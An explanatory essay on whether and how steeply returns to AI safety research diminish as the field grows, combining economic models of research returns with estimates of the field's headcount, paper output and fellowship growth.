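# Diminishing returns to AI safety research, and what the field's growth does to the value of early work

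## What does it mean for returns to safety research to diminish?

AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding something and how to keep control of it if it is. Some concerns policy, such as who may build these systems and on what terms. The AI safety field is made up of the people and organisations that do or support this work. Field-building is work that increases the number or ability of future researchers, such as recruiting students, training them and founding organisations for them to join. The same organisation often does both research and field-building. FAR.AI, for example, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to expand both, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

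Each additional person or dollar in a field is usually expected to achieve less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal returns. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained the idea in a talk using the example of a goldfield. The first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground. Later arrivals need shovels, then bigger teams and heavy machinery, and each ounce takes more work than the last.

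### Marginal and average returns

The marginal return is what one more unit of work or money adds, given what others are already doing. The average return is the total achieved divided by the number of units. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, illustrates the difference with a charity's budget. Going from nothing to $500,000 adds as much money as going from $4.5 million to $5 million, but if returns diminish, the first increase probably does more good.

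When estimating how much a career in AI safety would reduce risk, it is easy to confuse the average researcher's contribution with what one more researcher would add. Suppose that 1,000 researchers together lower the risk of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each, and that 500 researchers would have managed 7 of those points. The other 500 then add 3 points, or 0.006 each, and on a smooth curve through these figures the next person to join adds about 0.005, half the average. These figures are invented, but whenever half the people would achieve more than half the total, the average overstates what a newcomer would add because it includes the larger contributions of earlier researchers.

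Researchers also differ a great deal in the value of what they produce. If a few people do most of the valuable work, the typical researcher falls well below the mean. Someone can reasonably plan on producing the mean if they know nothing about how they will compare with other researchers, but they should use good evidence about their own ability instead if they have it.

The claim that returns diminish also assumes that all else is equal, which people tend to forget. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, has said that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work. Better models give researchers more realistic things to study, which can make each hour of research more valuable even as the field's growth pushes the marginal return down. If growth cuts the marginal return to 60% of its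 old level and better models double the value of every hour, the next researcher adds 20% more than before.

Returns also don't have to fall from the first dollar. A laboratory that must buy equipment before its first experiment gets nothing from half the equipment, so its returns increase at first. Effective Altruism Concepts cites Michael Dickens, who argued in 2016, when the field was much smaller than it is today, that work on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future) showed no detectable diminishing returns.

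### Steepness

To say that returns diminish is to say very little until one says how fast. A convenient way to do it is with a single number, the steepness, written η (the Greek letter eta):

marginal return ∝ size^(−η)

Size here can mean people, money or accumulated work, and the choice between them matters. At η = 0, the thousandth researcher adds as much as the first. At η = 1, returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of progress.

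| Steepness (η) | Marginal return after the field doubles | Marginal return after it grows tenfold | Growth that halves the marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 40% | 5.7 times |
| 0.7 | 62% | 20% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 times |

The field's total output keeps rising as it grows, so the growth isn't wasted even when the marginal return is low. If the formula holds over the whole range, a field ten times larger achieves about four times as much at η = 0.4 and about twice as much at η = 0.7.

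*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why a single number, η, can describe how returns diminish. It assumes that funders take the best opportunities first, and that the room for spending at or above a given cost-effectiveness follows a power law, so that halving the required cost-effectiveness always multiplies the room by the same factor. The marginal return then falls with a constant η, which is what "isoelastic" in the title means. If halving the required cost-effectiveness doubles the room, η is 1. If it multiplies the room by 5.7, η is 0.4. Returns diminish more slowly in the second case because more opportunities are only slightly worse than the best ones.

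The formula is an approximation that holds only over some range. It fails at zero, because with η at 1 or more it implies that the first dollar does infinite good. The post also leaves open how real opportunities are distributed. In a reply, Cotton-Barratt suggested that the answer may differ between finding breakthroughs and buying research. Breakthroughs may get harder in a way that produces logarithmic returns, while a funder who advertises a willingness to pay could find plenty of mediocre research to buy.

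Funders use figures like these. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model its giving through GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, and later described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking. After tenfold growth, the marginal return is 42% of its original level in the first case and 10% in the second. *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* suggests why a funder would treat the two differently. It describes GiveWell's marginal recommendations as losing less cost-effectiveness with more funding than Open Philanthropy's other grants tend to. Neither figure was measured for AI safety, so applying either one there is a guess.

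### The neglectedness heuristic

Most people meet diminishing returns in the form of a rule of thumb: work on what few others work on. Cotton-Barratt, who prefers the word "uncrowdedness", writes the value of a little extra work on a problem as a product:

(value of solving 1% more of the problem) × (% solved per 1% more work) × (1 ÷ total work)

This is algebraically true because the terms cancel. It becomes a rule of thumb when someone treats the middle term as roughly constant, which amounts to assuming logarithmic returns. If two problems are alike except that 100 people work on one and 10,000 on the other, a newcomer adds 100 times as much to the less crowded one at η = 1, but only about six times as much at η = 0.4. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2020) objects that returns curves differ in scale and shape, and that one cannot infer the value of the next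 dollar from the resources already invested without allowing for both.

Funders use the rule when better estimates are hard to get. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied it to lead poisoning. Philanthropists spent about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost to lead, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. That made lead worth a closer look, but it did not establish whether the next dollar would accomplish anything. Oehlsen treats neglectedness as valuable only as a proxy for cost-effectiveness.

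The rule also depends, less obviously, on how other people choose what to fund. It works well if their reasons are unrelated to impact. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers the opposite extreme, in which all other funders are well informed and share one's values. They would move money from weaker causes to stronger ones until the last dollar did equal good everywhere. A cause with $10 million and a cause with $100 million would then be equally good places for the next dollar, because the larger one would have attracted ten times the money by being ten times as important or tractable. A cause with no funding at all would probably be bad. Real funders fall somewhere in between, so it makes sense to ask why few people work on a cause. Neglect is a good sign if the reason is that others care less about the outcome, but not if they know something discouraging.

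Some safety work may have little marginal value even when few people do it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post from 2026, argues that AI companies pay for safety up to the point where another dollar of it earns them no more than a dollar spent on making their systems more capable, so an outsider who does work that companies want mostly replaces work they would have paid for. The post exempts policy advocacy and research on severe risks that has little commercial use. It does not measure what companies would have done on their own, and it concedes that people who care about severe risks probably do the job better than commercial incentives require. I think the argument is best read as a warning against judging the value of more charitable work only by how much charitable work already exists, because companies may supply the same work regardless.

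### Three reasons for the decline

So far "size" has covered several different things. Returns fall partly because people have already solved the easy problems. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of books on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), where the first matters more than the 101st. This decline depends on the research stock, the accumulated useful results of all work to date, and it is permanent. If every researcher stopped work for ten years, the easy problems would remain solved.

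Returns can also diminish because of crowding. When many people work at the same time, some unknowingly run the same experiment, and others queue for the same computers or wait for a colleague to finish a result. Crowding depends on the number of people working this year, so it would ease if half of them left. The usual summary is the parallelisation exponent (λ), which relates the number of people working in a year to that year's output.

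Expanding quickly also strains the field. New people need teaching and managing, which leaves experienced researchers less time for their own work. The strain depends on how fast the field is growing, and it fades once growth slows and the recruits gain experience.

Two fields of the same size can have very different amounts of past work behind them. Consider two imaginary fields that both have 1,000 researchers today. One has had 1,000 every year for twenty years, so it has 20,000 person-years of work behind it. The other has doubled every year, with 500 people last year and 250 the year before, which adds up to only about 1,000 person-years of past work. The fields are equally crowded. The young field has many more easy problems left, but at least half of its researchers are in their first year.

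The distinction affects how much early work is worth. Suppose that all that matters is how much the field has solved by some deadline, and that this depends only on total work. Then an extra year of work is worth the same in the field's first year as in its last. If an early researcher had stayed away, someone else would have solved the easy problem, everyone after them would have been one step behind, and the field would have solved one fewer hard problem by the deadline. So getting the easy problems isn't enough to make early researchers do the most good, though people often say it is. The early year is worth more only if there is some other reason, such as less crowding, results that make later work more productive, or harm that arrives before the deadline.

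### What depends on the answer

A person choosing a career needs to compare the marginal return in AI safety with the marginal return elsewhere, over the years they would be working. A funder needs to make the same comparison between causes. Oehlsen describes Open Philanthropy's global health work as moving money towards whatever does more good at the margin, and holding it back when no grant meets its standard for funding.

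Donors can also choose when to give by saving their money. Say savings earn 5% a year, turning a dollar into $1.22 after four years, and the field's spending doubles over that time. If the return on a grant depends on the field's size in the year it is made, the saved dollar achieves 92% as much as a dollar given today at η = 0.4, and 61% as much at η = 1. Other considerations can easily outweigh this effect. The essay *We need unhobbled donors* urges donors to move quickly because political windows are closing and young people are choosing careers now. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for calculating the best spending schedule.

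Organisations often have to choose between hiring a researcher and hiring a recruiter. Suppose the same salary buys either one year of research now or a year of recruiting that leads to five extra years of research later, when the field is ten times larger. Suppose also that the later researchers are just as able and that returns decline entirely because of crowding. At η = 0.4, the five later years are worth about two years of research now, so recruiting is better. At η = 0.7, the two options are about equal. At η = 1, the five later years are worth half a year of research now, so hiring the researcher is better. Now suppose instead that returns decline entirely because easy problems run out, and that only the total progress by the deadline matters. A year of research is then worth the same whenever it happens, so recruiting is worth five times as much as hiring the researcher, whatever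 the value of η.

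## How large is the AI safety field, and how fast is it growing?

About 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Two people who each work half time count as one FTE. About 600 FTEs did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated a total of about 400, including 300 in technical research.

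Growing from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year. But McAleese's own fitted growth rate for technical staff since 2010 is 21% a year, and the number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences grew by about 109% a year between 2019 and 2025. After five years, a field growing at the highest of these rates would be 15 times the size of one that started equal and grew at the lowest.

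### Counting people

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find, with the year it began, and estimated how many people at each work on safety. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and made what he calls an intuitive guess. He listed technical and non-technical organisations separately. The technical list has 67 active organisations and 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Its largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40. The largest on the non-technical list is the European AI Office, also with 50.

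He had no headcounts for past years, so to estimate a growth rate he assumed that every organisation had been its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers on the list, so the model includes 30 there in every year since 2010. Under this assumption, the field grows only when someone starts a new organisation. That is probably why the fitted growth rate for technical staff (21%) is so close to the rate for technical organisations (24%).

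The assumption also makes the field look too large in its early years, which lowers the growth rate. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high. Growing from 30 people to 604 in ten years takes a rate of 35% a year. In 2022, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, and he got 28%.

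Comparing the two headcounts directly avoids this problem, but the 2022 figure is very uncertain. Before rounding it was 363, with a range from 140 to 761. The field grew by only 13% a year to 2025 if the true number was 761, and nearly doubled every year if it was 140. The range is probably too wide, because McAleese got it by adding up the lowest and highest plausible figures for every organisation, and the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

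The two lists also cover different people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society together account for 48 of the non-technical staff in 2025. All three existed in 2022 but are missing from the earlier list, so some of the apparent growth comes from counting more organisations. For technical staff, the difference in coverage makes growth look smaller, because the 2022 count included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and students, and the 2025 count has no such group. Technical staff grew by 30% a year if the 2022 figure includes those 80 people, and by 45% if it doesn't.

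### Who the headcounts miss

McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so he missed, for example, a professor who studies how to detect deception in language models but whose group isn't seen as a safety group. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is on the list, made this objection and added that many Chinese institutes were missing too. The researcher also said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. McAleese accepted that he had really measured the number of people at AI safety organisations. He had already written, in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that he suspected safety work in universities was growing faster than the new organisations.

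Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up between the two posts. If he keeps finding people who had been working on safety for years, there are presumably more he hasn't found yet. The reader estimated that the true number of technical staff was 50% to 100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200. However, some of the upward revision came from the new assumption about organisations' past sizes, which makes it weaker evidence of missing people. The list also overcounts in places. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

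Nobody appears to have repeated the full count in 2026, but Parmy Olson's Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* gives a newer figure for the largest companies. She asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to identify safety staff from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese lists 105 people at the first three companies and omits xAI. Replacing his 105 with the new figure would raise his total from about 1,100 to about 1,370.

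Some of the difference comes from definitions. Glass.ai included people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, and even some participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, though none would give its own number. Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across its main teams. If so, counting safety staff at an AI company may require deciding what share of an ordinary engineer's week to include.

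### Counting papers

Counting papers can measure work by people who have no connection to a safety organisation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety (risks from advanced or misaligned systems), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

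| Year | Papers on AI safety | Safety's share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The 109% annual growth rate comes from the rise from 9 safety papers in 2019 to 744 in 2025. Part of that growth reflects the conferences' own expansion, since they accepted about 29% more papers each year. Safety's share of accepted papers grew by about 62% a year. The 2019 count is also so small that a few borderline papers affect the rate, which would be 86% if the model had found 18 safety papers that year. But the growth has continued since the numbers became large enough to trust. Safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, and two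 of the conferences have already accepted more of them in 2026 than all three did in 2025.

Most of the new papers come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. The project searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that had available text. Papers without a link therefore account for about 85% of the increase. The true share is probably a little lower, because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and could only find organisations on the list.

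Whether those outside papers make the field larger in the sense that matters for diminishing returns depends on their content, and the classification doesn't measure how much a paper would help to prevent a catastrophe. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a separate database of close to 4,000 papers, built by following citations from an initial 350. Its creator thinks that most of them are not substantive, and that academics mainly write papers to get cited and build careers. That is one person's impression, but if it is right, a newcomer who wants to prevent severe harm faces much less competition for good problems than the number of papers suggests.

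Conference papers also give a distorted picture of which topics are crowded. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers, more than any other topic. AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has 9. Yet McAleese's list includes organisations that specialise in control, such as Redwood Research with 10 FTEs. Safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts, which the dataset leaves out. Even so, a gap this large suggests that interpretability is more crowded than control, and for someone choosing a topic, the number of people working on it matters more than the size of the whole field.

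### Fellows

Another sign of growth is the number of people in research fellowships, where newcomers do a project with guidance from someone more experienced, often over a few months. In April 2026, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships during the year, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the entire field. The estimate wasn't broken down by programme, and some people probably complete more than one. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a lack of interest isn't limiting their size.

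Fellows hardly appear in the headcounts. McAleese gives MATS, one of the best-known programmes, 20 FTEs. If the average fellowship lasts three months, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows do 500 to 625 person-years of work, about as much as all the technical staff on his list do in a year. If only a quarter of them went on to full-time jobs in the field, they would increase the 2025 total by 45% to 57% in a year, before subtracting anyone who left. Both the three months and the quarter are guesses, and the field may not have enough mentors and jobs for so many people. Still, with this many fellows, growth as low as 21% would be surprising unless most of them end up working outside the field.

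### Why the growth rates differ, and where they lead

The growth rates of 21%, 40% and 109% differ partly because they cover different periods. The 21% covers 2010 to 2025, including a slow first decade, while the 40% covers only 2022 to 2025. But the gap between headcount growth and paper growth is even wider when both are measured over the same period. From 2022 to 2025, headcount grew by 40% a year and conference papers by about 149%.

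Outsiders explain much of the rest, but not all of it, since a machine-learning researcher who switches topics adds safety papers without joining a safety organisation. Papers with a link to a safety organisation, programme or funder also rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, or about 63% a year, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. People with such links probably publish more conference papers each than they used to, and there are probably more of them than McAleese counted. Safety researchers' output was also growing well before the recent boom. A comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a study, *Understanding AI alignment research*, which found that preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, or by at least 82% a year.

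The table below applies each rate to the 1,100 people counted in 2025. The last two columns show the marginal return in 2030 as a percentage of its 2025 level, assuming that it depends only on the number of people working that year.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | People in 2030 | Marginal return at η = 0.4 | Marginal return at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (technical FTEs, fitted 2010–2025) | 3.6 years | 2,900 | 68% | 39% |
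| 40% (all FTEs, 2022–2025) | 2.1 years | 5,900 | 51% | 19% |
| 109% (conference papers, 2019–2025) | 11 months | 44,000 | 23% | 2.5% |

The last row is not a realistic forecast. If safety papers and the conferences both kept growing at their 2019–2025 rates, safety would make up 68% of accepted papers in 2030 and more than 100% in 2031. Growth in safety papers therefore has to slow a great deal within a few years. Headcount could keep growing by 40% a year for longer if funding keeps up and organisations can train the people they hire.

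A reasonable estimate is that the number of people trying to prevent severe harm from AI grows by 40% a year, though 25% or 50% would also fit the evidence. Whether the rate is 21% or 40% matters most if returns fall steeply. At η = 1, a researcher in 2030 would add half as much under 40% growth as under 21% growth, while at η = 0.4 they would add about a quarter less.

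## Why should returns fall as a field grows, and how steeply?

How much a researcher in 2030 will add depends a good deal on η, and people who have to pick a value without data often pick 1, the logarithmic case. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), which collects a series of posts, gives two arguments for that choice. One is about a single problem of unknown difficulty, and the other is about a field of problems, some much harder than others.

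### A single problem of unknown difficulty

It's easy to estimate roughly what it would take to give every child a laptop, but nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a concrete description of human values. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt models such a problem as having a fixed difficulty, D, which is the total work needed to solve it, and assumes that any less work achieves nothing.

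He suggests giving each order of magnitude the same probability, so that D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. The chance that someone has solved the problem by the time total work reaches R is then:

ln(R/min) ÷ ln(max/min)

Here min and max are the least and the most work that the problem could plausibly need, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose they are 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, which are guesses. After 5,000 researcher-years the chance is 23%. Every doubling of total work adds 10 percentage points, whether from 5,000 to 10,000 or from 50,000 to 100,000. The next researcher-year adds 1 ÷ (R × ln(max/min)), so η is 1. That is about 0.003 percentage points at 5,000 researcher-years and a tenth of that at 50,000.

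The AI safety field has probably done near 5,000 person-years of work. If it had 1,100 people in 2025 and had always grown by 40% a year, its total would have been about 3,850 person-years by the end of 2025 and would pass 5,000 during 2026. However, people have spread that work over many problems.

The figure of 0.003 is an estimate made at the start, before anyone knows whether the first 5,000 researcher-years will solve the problem. If they don't, D must be higher than 5,000, and the probability that was on lower values moves to the higher ones. The next researcher-year then adds 1 ÷ (R × ln(max/R)), or 0.0038 percentage points, which is 30% more. The return also falls more slowly. If the problem is still unsolved at 50,000 researcher-years, the next one adds 18% as much as it did at 5,000, compared with 10% in the estimate made at the start. Over that range the return falls as if η were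 about 0.75.

For an unsolved problem, the formula no longer depends on the minimum, so we only have to guess the maximum. Raising the maximum tenfold, to 10 million researcher-years, lowers the return at 5,000 researcher-years by only about a third, from 0.0038 to 0.0026 percentage points.

All this assumes that the problem has a solution. When a reader asked about this, Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying the result by the probability that it does. If that probability starts at 80%, it falls to 75% after 5,000 unsuccessful researcher-years and to 63% after 50,000. The return at 50,000 is then 15% of the return at 5,000, which corresponds to an η of 0.83. Doubt about whether a problem can be solved makes returns fall faster, because each year of failure is also evidence that it can't be.

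Cotton-Barratt accepts that one more researcher-year today won't finish a problem like this, but says decisions should depend on the difference the extra work makes in the end. A soluble problem will probably get solved eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. If there is a deadline, R should be the total that the field will have reached by then. With growth of 40% a year, that total is about 20,700 at the end of 2030. An extra researcher-year today then adds about 0.0009 percentage points to the chance of a solution by that date, a quarter of the 0.0038 above.

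Equal probability for each order of magnitude describes ignorance, and sometimes people know more than that. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 researcher-years, a lot of the probability belongs at exactly that figure. If part of the job is routine work of known size, D can't be smaller than that. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for using the model is that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability. The example here narrowly fails, since it puts a third in each.

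### Many problems of different difficulty

Most fields work on many problems at once. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, assumes that the difficulty of these problems is spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are as valuable as easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. Researchers start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

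His example has 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest takes 1 unit of work and each later one takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units. Because the benefits are equal, the best order is easiest first.

| Total work | Problems solved | Added by the last doubling | Work needed for the next problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | | 2.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 9 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 36 | 11 | 5.8 |
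| 200 | 49 | 13 | 10.9 |
| 400 | 62 | 13 | 20.6 |
| 800 | 76 | 14 | 40.8 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 14 | 80.7 |

After the first few rows, each doubling of total work solves 13 or 14 more problems, because difficulty doubles every 14 problems. The next 14 take twice as much work as the last 14, which is about as much as the field has done so far. The marginal return falls less steeply early on. Going from 25 to 50 units of work lowers it to about 64% of its previous level, while going from 800 to 1,600 halves it.

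Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. At the other extreme, they might know nothing and divide their work equally among all unsolved problems. After 1,000 units of work they would have solved 58 problems, compared with 80 for researchers who could recognise the easy ones. Their returns would then fall more slowly. Doubling the work to 2,000 units would cut the marginal return by a factor of only 1.4, because the work would be shared among fewer and fewer unsolved problems. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is mostly an artefact of starting with a short list. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9, close to the factor of 2 for logarithmic returns.

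I worry more about the assumption that difficulty and value are unrelated. He himself notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits. If a problem that is ten times as hard is typically half as valuable, η rises from 1 to 1.3. If it is typically twice as valuable, η falls to 0.7. Either seems plausible for AI safety. Basic precautions that any company could adopt may prevent a lot of harm, but perhaps only very difficult research can solve the problems that would lead to the worst outcomes. If one of those problems matters more than everything else put together, the single-problem argument is the better guide.

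### The examples in support

If returns are logarithmic, a field whose resources grow exponentially should progress at a steady rate, because each doubling takes the same time and adds the same amount. Cotton-Barratt gives several examples of roughly logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a constant rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, as one would expect if firms learn in proportion to what they make and each improvement cuts costs by a percentage. People's quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of their consumption, perhaps because they buy the cheapest big improvements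 first.

These examples fit the prediction, but they don't show that fields slow down because the easy problems run out. Cotton-Barratt says that this may not fully explain the trend for drugs, and stricter regulation could produce the same straight line. Rescher's result depends on which discoveries one calls first-rate. The examples also come mostly from mature fields. A paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt mentions, compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. A square root means an η of 0.5, so tenfold growth leaves the marginal return at 32% of its original level instead of 10%. Counting first-rate contributors is a crude way to measure progress, but because AI safety is a new field, the result is some reason to expect a gentler decline there.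 Direct measurements of research productivity are better evidence than these examples.

Even a correct η describes only how returns change with the field's size. Estimating how large the returns are also requires a measure of progress. Cotton-Barratt shows how this could work for medicine. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3% increase in total resources adds 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14 months. Nobody has an equivalent of life expectancy for AI safety, so people can apply the shape of the curve to the field but have to guess its scale.

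### When harder problems are more common

Cotton-Barratt's list has equally many problems at every level of difficulty. Other lists give other values of η. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* uses a power law called a Pareto distribution, in which the amount that can be spent at a cost-effectiveness of x or higher is proportional to x^(−α). A higher α means more mediocre opportunities for each excellent one. After funders have spent a total of E on the best opportunities, the cost-effectiveness of the next one is proportional to E^(−1/α), so η = 1/α.

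In the 100-problem list, α is 1. Solving every problem that takes up to 10 units takes about 190 units in total, and raising the limit to 20 brings the total to about 390. Accepting problems that are half as cost-effective therefore doubles the room for spending. If all the problems have equal benefits, one can also find η by counting how many more problems there are each time difficulty doubles.

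| Number of problems each time difficulty doubles | η | Marginal return after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 29% fewer | 2 | 1% |
| The same | 1 | 10% |
| 41% more | 0.67 | 22% |
| Twice as many | 0.5 | 32% |
| 3.2 times as many | 0.375 | 42% |

The last row shows Open Philanthropy's value for GiveWell's recommendations. At that value, doubling the funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of the last dollar by only 23%. Open Philanthropy expected a gentle decline because these charities mostly deliver goods that are easy to scale up. It expected returns to research and advocacy, which depend more on people, to be closer to logarithmic.

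The difference makes sense because a charity that gives children vitamin A supplements can do the same thing again in the next district, where the need may be only slightly smaller, but a researcher can't usefully answer the same question twice. Some AI safety work, such as running an established test on every new model, is more like giving out supplements, but most research is not. So 1 is a better first guess for safety research than 0.375, though Open Philanthropy described its view of research as a prior, and nobody has counted the problems in AI safety by difficulty.

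### Could returns rise before they fall?

In a field like AI safety, the marginal return may not be highest at the beginning. Without agreed methods, there may be no easy problems to pick, and early researchers may spend years working out which questions make sense, to the benefit of everyone who follows. A half-finished solution may also be worth nothing, like half a bridge. Total returns would then follow an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first, steep as success comes within reach, and flat again afterwards. If AI safety is still on the lower part of such a curve, growth raises the marginal return, and the field's neglect is a reason to stay out of it.

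The first case is a shortage of easy problems, which we can model by multiplying every difficulty in the 100-problem example by 100, so that the easiest problem takes 100 researcher-years. The first researchers now achieve very little, but the marginal return still falls, though slowly, by about 20% over the first 500 researcher-years. Going from 500 to 5,000 researcher-years leaves it at 36% of its level at 500, compared with 10% under logarithmic returns.

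Returns rise at first if researchers also can't tell which problems are easiest. In the original example, people who work equally on all 100 problems solve none until they have done 100 units of work, and then solve 16 by the time they reach 200. That is a fair picture of a field that seems stuck for years and then suddenly makes progress. But this burst comes early, and returns decline as before once it ends.

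The claim that early work makes later work easier is more serious. Suppose that solving a problem cuts the work needed for every remaining problem by 3%, because it leaves behind a tool or a clearer way of thinking. Each problem then takes only 1.85% more work than the last, and all 100 take 284 units instead of about 2,610. Returns still become logarithmic eventually, but on a long list each doubling of total work would solve 38 more problems instead of 14. If the cut is 5%, each problem takes slightly less work than the one before it, and returns never fall. Returns fall only if the cut is below 4.8%, and we can't know from first principles whether a field is above or below that threshold.

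The best reply is that scientists and drug developers also built tools and shared their methods, so the historical figures already include any help these gave. Even so, progress was only steady while resources grew exponentially. This suggests that better tools and methods have not usually offset the growing difficulty of the problems, at least in fields old enough to have such records. In a new field, they could do so for a time.

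The single-problem argument already assumes the most extreme S-shaped curve, in which work achieves nothing until the total reaches D. Returns still diminish because nobody knows what D is. If it could be anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000, there is always some chance that success is close, and averaging over the possible values of D turns the jump into a smooth curve.

How well this works depends on how uncertain people are. Suppose the best guess for D is 50,000 researcher-years, ten times the work done so far, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the view from the start of the field, without adjusting for the problem still being unsolved.

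| Range with about a two-in-three chance of containing D | Total work at which the marginal return peaks | Change in the marginal return from 5,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 100,000 | 31,000 | rises more than eightfold |
| 17,000 to 150,000 | 15,000 | rises by 54% |
| 5,000 to 500,000 | 250 | falls by 35% |

Someone who is confident that their best guess is within a factor of two or three of the answer should therefore expect returns to keep rising for a long time. With these numbers, returns are already falling at 5,000 if the range extends beyond a factor of about 4.6 on either side of that guess.

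The total effort that AI safety needs, D, is uncertain enough to make returns fall. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares the person-years needed to make AI systems reliably do what people intend with those that went into past projects. It puts the problem above steam engines and probably below the Apollo programme, and estimates that the work is 10% to 20% done. If that is a share of the total effort, and the field has done 5,000 person-years, D is between 25,000 and 50,000 person-years. A reader who trusted that range should expect returns to rise for years, but the post offers the percentage as a guess, and reasonable people could easily differ from it by a factor of five or more.

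Smaller thresholds, like the equipment a laboratory must buy before its first experiment, matter even less for the field as a whole. The field already has 67 technical organisations, so one more such threshold hardly changes the shape of the overall returns curve.

### New systems create new problems

All of these models assume that researchers work through a fixed list of problems. In AI safety the list keeps changing because AI systems keep changing. Nobody could test whether an AI model's written reasoning matched the way it reached its answer until AI models wrote out their reasoning. Some of the first experiments then needed little more than access to a model and a good idea. Cotton-Barratt noticed that in research generally, the number of questions people are working on usually goes up as more work is done in a field. New systems can also remove problems from the list. *How hard a problem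 is alignment* argues that some earlier concerns don't apply to large language models.

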